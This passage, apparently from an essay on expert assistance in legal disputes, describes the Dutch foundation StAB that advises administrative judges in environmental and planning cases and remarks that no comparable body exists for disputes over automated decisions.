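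The Netherlands has gone further for environmental and planning disputes, where a foundation called StAB employs specialists to advise administrative judges, free to the parties. StAB can apply what it learns in one case to later ones, and neither side is its client. It depends on public funding. Because a judge has to ask for its help, it can't help people decide whether to bring a case. There appears to be no equivalent body for disputes over automated decisions.
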